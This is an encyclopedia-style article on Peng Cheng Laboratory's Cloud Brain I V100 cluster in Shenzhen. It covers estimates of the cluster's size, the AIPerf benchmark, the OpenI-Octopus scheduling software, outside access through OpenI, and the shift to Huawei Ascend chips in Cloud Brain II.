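# Peng Cheng Cloud Brain I, the V100 GPU cluster of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen

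## What was Cloud Brain I, and who built it?

Peng Cheng Cloud Brain I (鹏城云脑I) was the first of three AI computing systems at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institution in Shenzhen, China. Most sources describe it as a cluster of NVIDIA V100 graphics processors with about 100 petaflops of computing power, dating from 2018 or 2019. Its successor, Cloud Brain II, uses Huawei chips, and the laboratory planned to complete a third, Cloud Brain III, in 2026.

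Much less public information exists about Cloud Brain I than about Cloud Brain II. The Chinese press gives a starting year and a headline figure for its size. The supplier and price are harder to establish, and even the evidence for which chip it used is weaker than one would expect. Many accounts also write "Peng Cheng Cloud Brain" without a number, so facts about Cloud Brain II are easily mistaken for facts about Cloud Brain I.

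### What kind of machine it was

An AI accelerator is a chip that does neural network arithmetic much faster than an ordinary processor, mainly by doing thousands of multiplications and additions at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for drawing images, suit this work well. The V100 was NVIDIA's 2017 data-center GPU.

A node is one server in a larger system. NVIDIA's (2017) data sheet for the DGX-1, a ready-made AI server, lists two 20-core Intel processors and eight V100s. The Intel processors run the operating system and prepare the data, and the V100s do the heavy arithmetic. Many AI servers of the period followed this pattern, though there is no evidence that Cloud Brain I contained this model.

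A cluster is a group of nodes that work on shared jobs, and the interconnect is the network that joins them. Accelerators that train one model together have to keep exchanging results, and they sit idle while they wait for them. *Towards Scalable Distributed Training of Deep Learning on Public Cloud Clusters* (2020) describes a typical cluster of 16 virtual servers from Tencent Cloud, each with eight V100s. Within a server, the GPUs communicated over NVLink, a direct connection that NVIDIA (2017) rates at 300 gigabytes per second in its V100 data sheet. The servers were connected by 25-gigabit Ethernet, which carries about 3 gigabytes per second in each direction, shared by each server's eight GPUs. A hundred GPUs on a slow network can therefore do much less useful work than their combined rating.

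A petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second, and Chinese reports often shorten it to "P". A petaflop figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. NVIDIA rates the faster version of the V100 at 7.8 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers and 15.7 trillion with 32-bit numbers. The rating is 125 trillion on the chip's Tensor cores, circuits that multiply 16-bit numbers for neural networks. Scientific simulations usually need 64 bits, while most of a neural network's training can use 16. Correct figures for the same hardware can therefore differ by a factor of sixteen. These ratings are also theoretical peaks, and benchmarks run on a real cluster give lower results.

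### The laboratory

LabIndex's *PCL*, an unsigned online directory entry, dates the founding of Peng Cheng Laboratory to March 2018. It classes the laboratory as a "new-type research institution" (新型研发机构), a Chinese category for research bodies that work outside the usual structures of universities and state academies. The founding director is Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist who made his career in video compression. Gao was still director in April 2025, when 天翼云 (2025), the cloud computing arm of the state-owned operator China Telecom, announced a joint laboratory with Peng Cheng. The company called Peng Cheng an important part of China's "national strategic science and technology force", the official term for institutions expected to work on state priorities.

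AI models are only part of the laboratory's work. In the China Science Daily report *鹏城实验室成果亮相2026国际电信联盟全球峰会*, 朱 (2026) gives its core fields as new-generation communication networks and computing networks, which link separate computing centers so that people can use them remotely. A laboratory working in these fields has reason to study a large cluster as well as use it.

The state clearly backed Cloud Brain I, but it is unclear how much of the money came from the central government, Guangdong province or the city of Shenzhen. LabIndex estimates the laboratory's annual budget at 10 to 12 billion yuan ($1.4 billion to $1.7 billion) without citing a source. Even if roughly right, that estimate is for years later, when the laboratory had much bigger machines to pay for, so it cannot be used to work out what Cloud Brain I cost.

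The best explanation of why the laboratory wanted its own AI machine comes from its director, Gao, who was arguing for Cloud Brain II. Gao calls that system "a must-have infrastructure" in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud*, a slide presentation with results from June 2021. The slides list research on deep learning theory and new computer architectures, the management of large clusters that mix different chips, and applications such as very large AI models and drug discovery. Gao also cites national AI strategy and local demand, saying the machine should strengthen AI research in the Greater Bay Area, the region around Hong Kong, Macau and Guangdong's main cities, and support major AI applications in Shenzhen.

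Much of this list would also have applied in 2018, since deep learning researchers need somewhere to train their models. But not all of it applies to the first machine, because one item is a place in China's 14th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2021. The emphasis on very large models probably also reflects when the slides were made, just after the laboratory had trained a language model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns.

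### When it ran, and where

*首次斩获两个一等奖！广东牵头14项成果获国家科学技术奖* (2026), an article in the Guangdong newspaper Southern Daily (南方日报), says that the Cloud Brain started at 100P in 2018, grew to 1,000P with the second generation in 2020, and was to reach 16,000P once the third was complete in 2026. The 2018 date is the clearest for the first machine, but it comes from one sentence in an article about science prizes, written eight years after the event. That sentence names neither the first machine's chip nor its builder.

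The 2018 date is plausible. If LabIndex's founding date is correct, the laboratory had about nine months that year to install a system. That is quick for a new institution but feasible for one buying existing products, and other Chinese buyers obtained V100s in quantity in 2018. A ranking of Chinese supercomputers by the China Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (CSIAM, 2018) includes a 2018 system at the online retailer JD with 480 V100s and 240 Intel processors.

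It is less clear whether "started at 100P" means that the machine reached its full size in 2018 or that the laboratory began the project then and added hardware through 2019. An announcement from late 2019 is relevant but ambiguously worded. SHINE's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* reports the launch of "Cloud Brain II Phase 1" and gives the computing power of Peng Cheng Cloud Brain as "currently 100 PFLOPS", with 1,000 or more planned for the following year. CDRinfo's *Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory Plan to Build 1000 PFLOPS Cloud Brain* (2019) carries the same announcement, dated November 30, 2019.

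The 100 petaflops may be those of the older machine, still the laboratory's main system while Huawei's hardware was arriving. That fits the 2018 figure in 南方日报, and it would mean that Cloud Brain I had reached its full size by November 2019 at the latest. The figure may instead describe the new Huawei phase, a first tenth of the planned 1,000, in which case the announcement would contain no information about Cloud Brain I. The first interpretation seems somewhat more likely because the sentence refers to the Cloud Brain in general and not to Cloud Brain II, but press releases are often imprecise about such distinctions.

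Gao's slides describe a National AI Competition, held in 2019 and 2020, whose later rounds ran on the "Cloud Brain". The slides do not say whether this was true in both years. If it was true in 2019, the laboratory had a working system that year, probably Cloud Brain I.

This evidence supports a start in 2018 and makes a working machine in 2019 likely, but it does not establish a completion date or a division into phases. In Chinese records, "phase one" (一期) can refer to either Cloud Brain I or the first phase of Cloud Brain II. How long Cloud Brain I stayed in use is also undocumented. The accounts from 2020 onward are about its successors, and none of them mentions a shutdown.

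Cloud Brain I's exact location within Shenzhen is not known. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) reports that Cloud Brain II moved into 3,011 square meters of the Shibilong Industrial Park in Xili, Nanshan District, in September 2020. This does not establish an address for Cloud Brain I, because the report describes a new installation and does not mention an older machine on the site.

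### Who built it

The laboratory owned and ran Cloud Brain I, but its builders are otherwise undocumented. No company appears in the press accounts as the supplier of the servers or as the integrator, the firm that assembles servers, network and software into a working cluster. No university appears as a partner in building it, and no price has been published.

The well-documented list of builders for a "Peng Cheng Cloud Brain" is for Cloud Brain II. 熊 (2026), in *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新*, reports that the laboratory, Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua University and others won a first prize in China's State Science and Technology Progress Award on July 8, 2026. The winning project's title includes "Peng Cheng Cloud Brain" with no number, but the citation is for an AI computing system made entirely from domestic technology, and it names Cloud Brain II as the result. Cloud Brain I uses American GPUs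 and cannot be the system that won, so the award is not evidence that Huawei or the two universities built it. Gao's post at Peking University makes some involvement by that university plausible but does not show it.

The identification of the chip as the V100 also rests partly on inference. In the 2021 slides, Gao lists Huawei's Ascend 910, the accelerator in Cloud Brain II, as twice as fast as the V100. The slides also present the design of a Cloud Brain II node as a change from two x86 processors, the type that Intel makes, to four of Huawei's Kunpeng processors. NVIDIA GPUs were normally paired with two x86 processors at the time, so both details fit an older machine built on V100s. Neither proves it, because the V100 was the standard point of comparison for AI chips in those years, and Gao does not say that the x86 design was that of Cloud Brain I. The common description of the machine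 as a V100 cluster is probably correct, but Gao, the laboratory's director, does not confirm it in these slides.

News coverage does not name the supplier of Cloud Brain I, but it was most likely a Chinese server company, because similar buyers used one. JD bought its V100 cluster from the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon, according to CSIAM, and a Shenzhen university bought one from Lenovo in the same year. Huawei is also a possibility, since the CSIAM ranking includes clusters of conventional Huawei servers from 2018, before the company sold Ascend systems. A public tender notice may still exist, and it would probably show both the supplier and the price.

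### Was it Shenzhen's first GPU-based AI cluster?

The claim that Cloud Brain I was the first GPU-based AI cluster in Shenzhen is hard to defend without qualification because of two other machines in the city.

| | Nebulae | TaiYi, GPU partition | Cloud Brain I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen | Southern University of Science and Technology | Peng Cheng Laboratory |
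| Earliest date | June 2010 ranking | November 2018 ranking | 2018, from a press account of 2026 |
| GPU | NVIDIA Tesla C2050 | NVIDIA V100 | NVIDIA V100, by common description |
| Manufacturer | Dawning (now Sugon) | Lenovo | Unknown |
| Performance | 1.27 petaflops measured, 2.98 peak | 1.50 petaflops measured, 2.41 peak | About 100 petaflops, precision unstated |

Shenzhen already had a large GPU machine, Nebulae, before Cloud Brain I. Nebulae combined Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs and ranked second in the June 2010 TOP500, the twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It was a general scientific supercomputer that predated the deep learning boom, which began around 2012. Researchers could have trained neural networks on its GPUs, but the center did not acquire it for that purpose.

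TaiYi is the more difficult case because it had the same GPU as Cloud Brain I at about the same time. TOP500's *TaiYi GPU* gives 2018 as the year of installation and ranks the V100 partition 208th that November; it fell to 453rd by November 2020. The entry does not give the number of GPUs, but the total of 29,400 cores matches 300 V100s exactly if each counts as 80 cores (as in the JD entry) and comes with one 18-core Intel processor. At 16-bit precision, 300 V100s have a combined peak of roughly 35 petaflops. The TOP500 benchmark uses 64-bit arithmetic, so the ranking lists the same hardware at 1.50 petaflops, which cannot be compared directly with Cloud Brain I's 100 petaflops.

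Cloud Brain I was the city's first V100 cluster only if it was running before TaiYi's V100 partition, and the date "2018" is too imprecise to establish that. It may more plausibly have been the first large GPU cluster that a public institution in Shenzhen dedicated to AI, since TaiYi was a university's general research machine, whereas Peng Cheng Laboratory intended its system for AI. This claim is limited to public institutions because Huawei and Tencent are both headquartered in the city, and companies do not have to announce the clusters they build for themselves. Even this narrower claim is inferred from the dates of three machines, and an earlier public cluster that never entered a ranking would disprove it.

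The Chinese press uses the word "first" for Cloud Brain II rather than Cloud Brain I. 熊 calls Cloud Brain II the first very large AI computing system made entirely in China, and 南方日报 calls it the country's first fully self-controlled AI platform at the scale of 1,000 petaflops. Both descriptions require Chinese chips, so neither could apply to Cloud Brain I, which uses NVIDIA GPUs.

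## How much computing power did it have?

The usual figure is 100 petaflops. If that is right, it is almost certainly the GPUs' combined theoretical peak at 16-bit precision, which would take about 800 V100s. But no known source gives the number of GPUs, and a remark by the laboratory's director in November 2019 leaves open the possibility that the machine had only around 20 petaflops.

### The published figures

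南方日报 gives the clearest performance figure for Cloud Brain I, 100P for 2018. The newspaper defines "P" but doesn't state the numerical precision. No known source attributes a node count, storage capacity or network speed to Cloud Brain I by name.

More detailed figures for the "Peng Cheng Cloud Brain" usually describe Cloud Brain II. Gao's slides list 4,096 AI processors and 64 petabytes of storage for that machine. Shenzhen Government Online (2020) reports that Cloud Brain II also scored 7,043.99 on IO500, a ranking of storage systems.

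Two other sources give hardware details that might describe Cloud Brain I, but neither names it. Gao's slides present Cloud Brain II's network as an upgrade from two 25-gigabit links to two 100-gigabit links. The 25-gigabit links could have belonged to Cloud Brain I or to a standard Huawei design that the laboratory improved. In 2020, the laboratory's researchers benchmarked a V100 cluster with a 100-gigabit network. If that cluster was Cloud Brain I, Gao's 25-gigabit figure probably refers to something else.

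### What 100 petaflops means in V100s

The number of GPUs needed to reach "100 petaflops" depends on which of the V100's speed ratings is counted. The table uses NVIDIA's ratings for the SXM2, the faster version of the chip, and assumes eight GPUs per node.

| Precision | Peak per V100 | V100s needed for 100 petaflops | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, on Tensor cores | 125 teraflops | 800 | 100 |
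| 32-bit | 15.7 teraflops | about 6,370 | about 800 |
| 64-bit | 7.8 teraflops | about 12,820 | about 1,600 |

A teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop. The 800 GPUs in the first row would have a combined peak of only 12.6 petaflops at 32 bits and 6.2 at 64 bits.

The number of GPUs needed for 100 petaflops at 16-bit precision varies slightly with the hardware. NVIDIA rates the plug-in card version of the V100 at 112 teraflops, which raises the count to about 890. Its data sheet for the DGX-1 server lists 960 teraflops for eight V100s, or 120 each, so 100 petaflops would take about 105 servers. In all of these cases, the total is between 800 and 900 GPUs.

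The 16-bit reading is a fairly safe inference. It can be checked against Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), a national AI supercomputer planned for early 2018, which used the same GPU and has ratings at two precisions. ABCI had 4,352 V100s and was rated at 550 petaflops at 16 bits and 37 at 64 bits. At NVIDIA's ratings of 125 teraflops per V100 at 16 bits and 7.8 at 64 bits, the GPUs total 544 and 34 petaflops. The small remainders presumably come from ABCI's 2,176 Intel processors. ABCI's 16-bit rating is therefore essentially the sum of its GPUs' Tensor core ratings, and at the same ratio a 100-petaflop machine would have about 790 V100s.

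If the 100 petaflops were measured at 32 bits, Cloud Brain I would have needed almost one and a half times as many V100s as ABCI, Japan's national machine, and at 64 bits almost three times as many. A 64-bit peak of 100 petaflops would have put it close to Sunway TaihuLight, the Chinese supercomputer that led the world rankings at 93 petaflops. A new laboratory could hardly have installed such a machine without anyone reporting it.

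The laboratory's own comparisons also suggest that Cloud Brain I's 100 petaflops is a 16-bit Tensor core figure. Gao's claim that the Ascend 910 is twice as fast as the V100 relies on the Ascend's 16-bit rating of 256 teraflops, which is double the V100's Tensor core rating but not its other ratings. Cloud Brain II's 1,000 petaflops is also a 16-bit figure, since 4,096 chips at 256 teraflops come to 1,049 petaflops. 南方日报 describes growth from 100P to 1,000P, which makes sense only if both figures use the same precision.

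At least one Chinese buyer used the 64-bit rating instead. HPCwire (2017) reported that the server maker Inspur would supply Central China Normal University with a cluster of 144 V100s in 18 servers, with a peak of 1 petaflop. The 64-bit rating gives 1.1 petaflops for that many V100s, while the Tensor core rating gives 18. The university wanted the cluster for physics as well as AI, which may explain the choice.

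Real programs fall short of the 16-bit peak partly because Tensor cores speed up only matrix multiplication and need a constant supply of numbers. The V100 reads 900 gigabytes per second from its memory, or about 450 billion 16-bit numbers. To reach 125 trillion operations per second, a program would have to use each number it reads in nearly 280 operations. Large matrix multiplications can do this, but many other steps in training a neural network cannot.

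### Which machine had 100 petaflops in November 2019?

The phrase "currently 100 PFLOPS" in the November 2019 announcement could describe either Cloud Brain I or Cloud Brain II Phase 1. The fullest version of the announcement is Huawei's press release in Japanese and English, *ファーウェイとPCLがCloud Brain IIを構築し、1000 PFLOPS規模でのAIクラスターの新章へと歩みだす* (2019).

Two details in the release suggest that the figure refers to the old machine. Hou Jinlong, a Huawei senior vice president, said "Right now we are building Cloud Brain II Phase 1", so the total may not yet have included the new hardware. The release also gives a range of 256 to 1,024 petaflops at 16 bits for the Atlas 900, the Huawei cluster chosen for Cloud Brain II. A 100-petaflop Phase 1 would have been well below that range and would have needed only about 390 Ascend 910s.

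Global Times' *Huawei and PCL jointly push AI one step further* (2019) has the same sentence about 100 petaflops, but without the word "currently", and leaves out Hou's remark about construction. Its readers could easily think the 100 petaflops referred to the new Huawei system.

However, *Huawei achieves AI breakthrough* (Chai and Ma, 2019) quotes Gao as saying at the launch that computing power would "increase five times" in the first stage and then by "another ten times next year". If the second increase was the planned step from 100 petaflops to 1,000, then 100 was the total after Phase 1. The older machine would have had about 20 petaflops, or 160 V100s in 20 nodes, and Phase 1 would have added about 310 Ascend chips.

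If the old machine already had 100 petaflops, the same two steps would bring it to 500 and then 5,000, far above the announced plan. Gao's remark fits the plan only if Gao meant ten times the original level, which would take the system from 100 to 500 and then to 1,000. That is possible, since the remark was spoken and reporters may have translated it, but "another ten times" more naturally means ten times the 500.

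A third possibility is that Phase 1 alone supplied the 100 petaflops. The older machine would then have had 20 petaflops if Gao's "five times" referred to the new hardware, or 25 if it referred to the combined total.

The 100-petaflop reading is still somewhat better supported, because it fits the wording of Huawei's release, the size range of the Atlas 900 and the figure 南方日报 gives for 2018. But the newspaper published that figure in 2026 and may have taken it from the 2019 announcement, so it may not be independent evidence. The best estimate for Cloud Brain I is therefore about 800 V100s, though 160 is a serious alternative.

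### A measured result: the AIPerf benchmark

*AIPerf* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark paper from Peng Cheng Laboratory, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, may provide a measurement of Cloud Brain I and the best description of its nodes. It reports tests of one cluster of V100s and one of Ascend 910s.

Ren and colleagues wanted a test that suited AI and worked on clusters of any size. LINPACK, the 64-bit test used to rank the TOP500, solves a system of linear equations, which is unlike most AI work. MLPerf, a widely used AI benchmark, trains neural networks, but its tasks are fixed in size. Their test, AIPerf, has the cluster search for good neural network designs, a task that grows with the number of nodes.

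The search starts from ResNet-50, a standard image recognition network. One node hands out the work. On each of the other nodes, the ordinary processors create new designs by adding blocks of layers to earlier ones. The accelerators then train the new designs on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training images. The nodes save their results to a shared list, which guides the next designs. From the fourth round, each node also tunes the number of images it processes at once and the size of the filters that scan them.

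The score is the number of arithmetic operations the training requires, divided by the time taken. Ren and colleagues calculate the operations from the dimensions of each network's layers. ResNet-50 needs about 23 billion operations per image, of which about 7.8 billion process the image and 15.2 billion work out how the network's parameters should change. For a full pass through the training images, this method gave a count about 5% below that of NVIDIA's profiling tool. The count doesn't depend on the chip, so the same method works for NVIDIA and Huawei hardware. The rules require at least 16-bit precision and an error rate of no more than 30%.

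The two clusters had the following specifications:

| | V100 cluster | Ascend 910 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per node | 8 V100s with NVLink | 8 Ascend 910s |
| Processor model | Intel Skylake 6151 | Huawei Kunpeng 920 |
| Memory per node | 512 GB | 2,048 GB |
| Solid-state storage | 5 TB | 5 TB |
| Network | 100 gigabits per second | 100 gigabits per second |
| AI software | TensorFlow 2.2 | MindSpore 1.0 |

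These specifications may not be exact. Ren and colleagues list two CPUs for every server, but Gao's totals for Cloud Brain II work out to four per node. Ren and colleagues also list InfiniBand, a specialized network for clusters, in a row labeled "Ethernet". The CPU model shows that the V100 servers were not standard DGX-1s, which used an older Intel chip.

On AIPerf, 4,096 Ascend 910s scored 194.53 peta-operations per second, or about 47 trillion per chip. That is about 19% of the chips' combined peak of 1,049 petaflops. The V100 tests started with 80 GPUs on 10 working nodes, but Ren and colleagues report the V100 scores only in graphs. The one NVIDIA score in the text, 56.1 tera-operations per second, comes from a separate test on 32 T4s, a smaller GPU. If 800 V100s had also reached 19% of their peak, they would have scored about 19 peta-operations per second. This is only an illustration,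 because the two clusters ran different software and the V100s' share could have been quite different.

A GPU can be busy all day and still reach a low share of its peak if it leaves most of its Tensor cores unused. In the V100 tests, GPU utilization, the share of time in which a GPU is running something, was high during training and fell between stages, while the system loaded data and prepared the next network.

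On both clusters, the AIPerf score grew almost in proportion to the number of accelerators. The benchmark puts less load on the network than training one large model would, because the nodes mostly train separate candidate models and exchange much less data. Good scaling on AIPerf therefore does not show that the V100 cluster could have trained a very large language model efficiently.

Ren and colleagues do not name either cluster. The Ascend system had 4,096 accelerators, as Cloud Brain II did, so it was clearly that machine or one of the same size. The V100 cluster was probably Cloud Brain I. The lead author worked at Peng Cheng Laboratory, which would have had little reason to borrow a V100 cluster if it had its own. But five of the nine authors were at Tsinghua, which could have supplied one, and the team could also have rented GPUs from a cloud provider. The range of tests does not show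 the machine's size either, because a run on 80 GPUs would fit on a cluster of 160 or 800. The benchmark's public code repository, which holds its specifications and procedures, is a likely place to find the cluster's name.

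## What was it used for, and who could use it?

Researchers at Peng Cheng Laboratory probably used Cloud Brain I through the web portal of OpenI-Octopus, the laboratory's own management software. Outsiders could use its V100s through the online platform of OpenI, an open-source community. There is little record of what either group did with the machine, and no known paper names it. Its V100s were still in service in March 2024, the last date for which there is evidence.

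### How a job reached the GPUs

OpenI-Octopus (启智章鱼) is software that shares a cluster among many users. *OpenI-Octopus*, by Li (2020), a system architect at the laboratory, gives the fullest account. The software went into service in 2019, and by September 2020 it managed more than 120 nodes with over 1,100 GPU cards. Li does not name the cluster, but it was probably Cloud Brain I, perhaps with later additions, because the laboratory is not known to have had another GPU system of that size.

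Researchers requested GPUs, processor cores and memory through the web portal. According to the software's README file on OpenI, the portal passed each request to a "REST server", a program that accepts commands in a standard form. Users could also send commands to this server from their own tools. The server handed the job to Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many machines, and a scheduler picked a node with enough free hardware. Another component tracked the job until it finished, and the portal displayed its status.

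On the node, the job ran inside a container, a package that holds a program together with the software versions it needs. This lets users who need incompatible versions share a server. For the AIPerf tests on what was probably Cloud Brain I, Ren and colleagues gave each container all the GPUs on a node, plus 30 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. The containers held Ubuntu 16.04, Python 3.5 and TensorFlow. They too used Kubernetes to start the containers, which is consistent with using Octopus but does not prove that they did.

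The scheduler determined whose job ran first and where. Octopus first used YARN, a scheduler from the big-data system Hadoop, and later switched to Volcano, which was written for Kubernetes. Li reports that the average wait fell from 60 seconds to 10. This is presumably the wait when GPUs were available, since Li also describes large numbers of jobs stuck in the queue when they were not.

Volcano let administrators divide the cluster into queues and set a quota for each project. It could also pack small jobs onto nodes that were already partly full. Without packing, eight free GPUs might be scattered over eight nodes, and a job that needed a whole node would have to wait.

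Urgent jobs were harder to handle. Volcano could already stop a low-priority job to make room for a more important one, but it did so at once and one container group at a time. That could damage several jobs to make room for one, and someone writing code in a live session could lose it without warning. The laboratory changed the rules in three ways:

- An urgent job could displace only lower-priority jobs in the same queue that were marked as interruptible.
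- The system stopped a whole job instead of pieces of several.
- A countdown ran first, and the system canceled the interruption if enough GPUs became free in the meantime.

Li reports GPU utilization of 90% or more when demand exceeded supply, and over 120,000 jobs since 2019. Even if the count began on January 1 of that year, the average is nearly 190 jobs a day. The total probably includes many short tests. Li does not give the number of users or the size of any project's quota.

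### What Octopus took from Microsoft

Octopus almost certainly descends from OpenPAI, an open-source system for managing GPU clusters that Microsoft researchers in China started. The Octopus README does not mention OpenPAI, but it shares several sentences with OpenPAI's README. For example, both describe their software as "particularly attractive to evaluate various research ideas" and welcome contributions from academia and industry in the same words.

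OpenPAI and Octopus also share developers. Microsoft credits Peking University, Xi'an Jiaotong University, Zhejiang University and the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) with helping develop OpenPAI. The OpenI README names the same four universities as the designers of Octopus and lists Peng Cheng Laboratory among its maintainers. Li's shorter list of developers includes the laboratory, Peking University and USTC. The laboratory and its partners therefore seem to have adapted an existing system, which would help explain how a new institution had working cluster software by 2019.

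The basic design was already in place at Microsoft. *OpenPAI* (Yang, 2018), presented at a Microsoft Research meeting, describes an architecture with a web portal, a REST server, Docker containers, Kubernetes and a modified Hadoop that handles the jobs. USTC had used it to share about 400 GPUs among 300 researchers and students, and Yang reports that utilization there rose from about 60% to over 75%.

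The two systems later diverged. Both dropped YARN, but Microsoft replaced it in OpenPAI 1.0 with its own scheduler, HiveD, or the standard Kubernetes one, while the Octopus team chose Volcano and wrote the new interruption rules. The team also added support for Chinese accelerators, including Huawei's Ascend chips and those of Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer. Because Octopus could manage both NVIDIA and Huawei hardware, a mention of it in a paper would not show which Cloud Brain the work ran on.

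### How outsiders got computing time

An alliance of Chinese companies, universities and research institutes organizes OpenI (启智社区), an open-source AI community. Its website has shared code and datasets, much like GitHub, but users can also run their projects there. *Explore Better AI*, an undated copy of the site's home page, offers developers a choice between V100 servers and Huawei's Atlas 900 cluster. Anyone who needs more can apply separately.

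The platform rationed its hardware with points. One user complained on OpenI that GPUs used up points too quickly and proposed charging one point an hour for each T4 card, three for a V100 and five for an A100, NVIDIA's successor to the V100. The actual rates were presumably higher. A beginner who had run short asked on OpenI how to earn more points. Users therefore seem to have earned points on the site, which would mean they didn't pay money for computing time, but no known source gives the official rates or says how many points a new user received. Because the complaint mentions A100s, it dates from the platform's later years, and the rules may have been different in 2019.

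According to a developers' ticket on OpenI, one group of V100s had no internet connection, so users could not download extra software in the usual way. Since January 2024, the user agreement has banned tools that let outside computers connect to a private network.

The home page also lists the "Pengcheng Cloudbrain" at 100 petaflops in 16-bit precision, which supports the inference about precision. But it attributes that total to the V100 servers and the Atlas 900 together. Taken literally, this means the V100s supplied less than 100 petaflops, which would favor the lower estimate of about 160 V100s for Cloud Brain I.

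The higher estimate of about 800 V100s still looks more likely, given Li's count of 1,100 cards. If all of them were V100s, their combined peak was about 138 petaflops. Some may have been cheaper models or bought after 2019, but if Cloud Brain I had only 160 V100s, that would have to be true of about 940 cards. Li's figure deserves more weight than the home page's total because it is a hardware count from an engineer who worked on the system, while the home page's total was out of date once Cloud Brain II had reached 1,000 petaflops.

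### What ran on it

Many papers acknowledge the "Pengcheng Cloud Brain" without giving a number. A paper from 2020 or later is evidence about Cloud Brain I only if it names that machine or reports using V100s at the laboratory. No known paper names Cloud Brain I, but some may exist, since acknowledgements are hard to search and the machine's name has several English spellings.

AIPerf is the only research project that can be linked to Cloud Brain I with any confidence, and even that link is an inference. The paper's acknowledgement, where the cluster would normally be named, contains only the unfilled placeholder "We thank xxxxxx".

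The best-documented use by outsiders is the National AI Competition of 2019 and 2020. Gao reports about 10,000 entrants from 13 countries and regions over the two years, with more than 40,000 submissions. The tasks came from four fields:

- **Wireless communication**, with a dataset of 6 million samples of radio channels.
- **Person re-identification**, which means recognizing the same person in images from different cameras.
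- **Satellite and aerial images**, with over a million samples in which each part of the image has a label, such as a type of land.
- **High-dynamic-range video**, with 10,000 pairs of ordinary and enhanced clips.

Only the later rounds ran on the Cloud Brain, so probably far fewer than 10,000 people used it. Any of these rounds held in 2019 probably used Cloud Brain I, while those held in 2020 could have used either generation. By 2021 the laboratory was offering its newer machine to outsiders. According to Gao's slides, more than 5,000 contestants in a software competition would have access to over 80 petaflops of Cloud Brain II.

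Little detail is available about the cluster's everyday use. Li says that Octopus served research teams working on transportation, healthcare and finance, with applications such as vehicle tracking, medical image recognition and quantitative trading, but gives no results or GPU counts for these. The large language models that made the laboratory better known ran on Ascend chips in Cloud Brain II.

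### The V100 withdrawals of 2024

By 2024, OpenI users could choose between the Qizhi (启智) cluster, which shares OpenI's Chinese name, and Zhisuan (智算, "intelligent computing"), a pool that linked several computing centers.

A user of the Zhisuan pool complained on OpenI that its V100s had gone offline that day. The only NVIDIA cards left were A100s, which were powerful but very scarce. Switching to the Chinese accelerators would have been hard, because many projects supported only CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and users would have had to study and rewrite the code themselves. The user wrote that most projects needed no more than 16 gigabytes of GPU memory, so older or cheaper NVIDIA cards would be enough.

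The complaint has no visible date, but it was made in about January 2024, since a copy of the page stored on May 9, 2024 lists a change to its title as four months old. The withdrawal was temporary. According to a later reply, the A100s, V100s and T4s were all available again.

Unlike the complaint, another ticket on OpenI identifies the center its V100 belonged to. A user had been using one V100 with 32 gigabytes of GPU memory, along with eight processor cores and 50 gigabytes of ordinary memory, at a location the platform listed as "鹏城云脑Ⅰ" (Peng Cheng Cloud Brain I). A day after the last session, the user could not restart the task, and new V100 tasks went to a different center in the pool. Staff replied that Cloud Brain I's V100s were temporarily offline for a driver upgrade. They warned that files left in a session could be lost when hardware was withdrawn, and told users to save their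 work elsewhere. They later announced that the V100s were back and that the files could be retrieved.

The task's name starts with the user's name, followed by what looks like a date, March 5, 2024, so the driver upgrade was probably separate from the January withdrawal. Cloud Brain I's V100s may well have been involved in both, since the January complaint describes a pool with no V100s left. But by March at least one other center in the pool also had V100s, so the January complaint cannot be tied to Cloud Brain I alone.

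This ticket is also the most direct evidence that Cloud Brain I used V100s. Gao's slides only imply it, but in the ticket both the laboratory's platform and its support staff connect the V100 with Cloud Brain I by name.

In a ticket about moving A100s from the Qizhi cluster into the Zhisuan pool, the OpenI developers mention a "new Cloud Brain 1" (新云脑1) but do not explain the term. It could mean a replacement machine, or the original hardware after the laboratory had moved it or connected it to new software. The second seems more likely for the V100s, because the laboratory already had A100s and would have had little reason to build a new machine around a chip from 2017.

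### Is it still running?

It is not known whether Cloud Brain I is still in use. No announcement of a shutdown has been found, nor any evidence that the machine was used after the V100s came back into service after the driver upgrade in 2024.

The developers' remark that the Qizhi cluster's GPUs were offline could be mistaken for such an announcement, but the OpenI ticket where they made it does not mention Cloud Brain I. They made the remark before late April 2024, when they closed the ticket, which was about V100s without internet access. The laboratory was moving at least some of the Qizhi cluster's GPUs into the Zhisuan pool, so "offline" may mean only that users could no longer reach them under the old name. Some of the Qizhi V100s may even have been part of the original Cloud Brain I.

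The platform was still running in April 2026. The page for OpenI's *release-v4.3.21*, a version of the rewritten Octopus software, has a menu entry called "Cloudbrain" with the words "Offline soon" beside it. The next entry is "Create Computing Task", so the label may mean that a new menu is replacing the old one. The label is not evidence that the laboratory was about to switch off any hardware.

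## Why did the laboratory's next machine use Huawei chips?

The most likely reasons are China's policy of favoring domestic technology and Huawei's wish for a prominent first customer for its new AI chips. US export controls may have made the choice more attractive, but they did not force it. Huawei and the laboratory launched Cloud Brain II almost three years before the United States restricted AI chips by performance, and the V100 fell below those limits. No known document records how the laboratory made the decision, so this explanation is based on dates and public statements.

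### Cloud Brain II

The launch on November 29, 2019 covered only Phase 1. According to Global Times, the system was based on the Atlas 900, a cluster Huawei had released two months earlier. The main installation in Nanshan followed in mid-September 2020, and Shenzhen Daily reported a plan for four Atlas 900 clusters. The finished machine had 4,096 Ascend 910s, so each cluster presumably had 1,024 chips and a peak of about 262 petaflops at 16-bit precision.

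According to Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020), the machine began trial operation in October 2020. Its 2,048 Kunpeng processors, at 0.49 teraflops or more each, add about 1 petaflop to the Ascend processors' nominal 1,000 petaflops.

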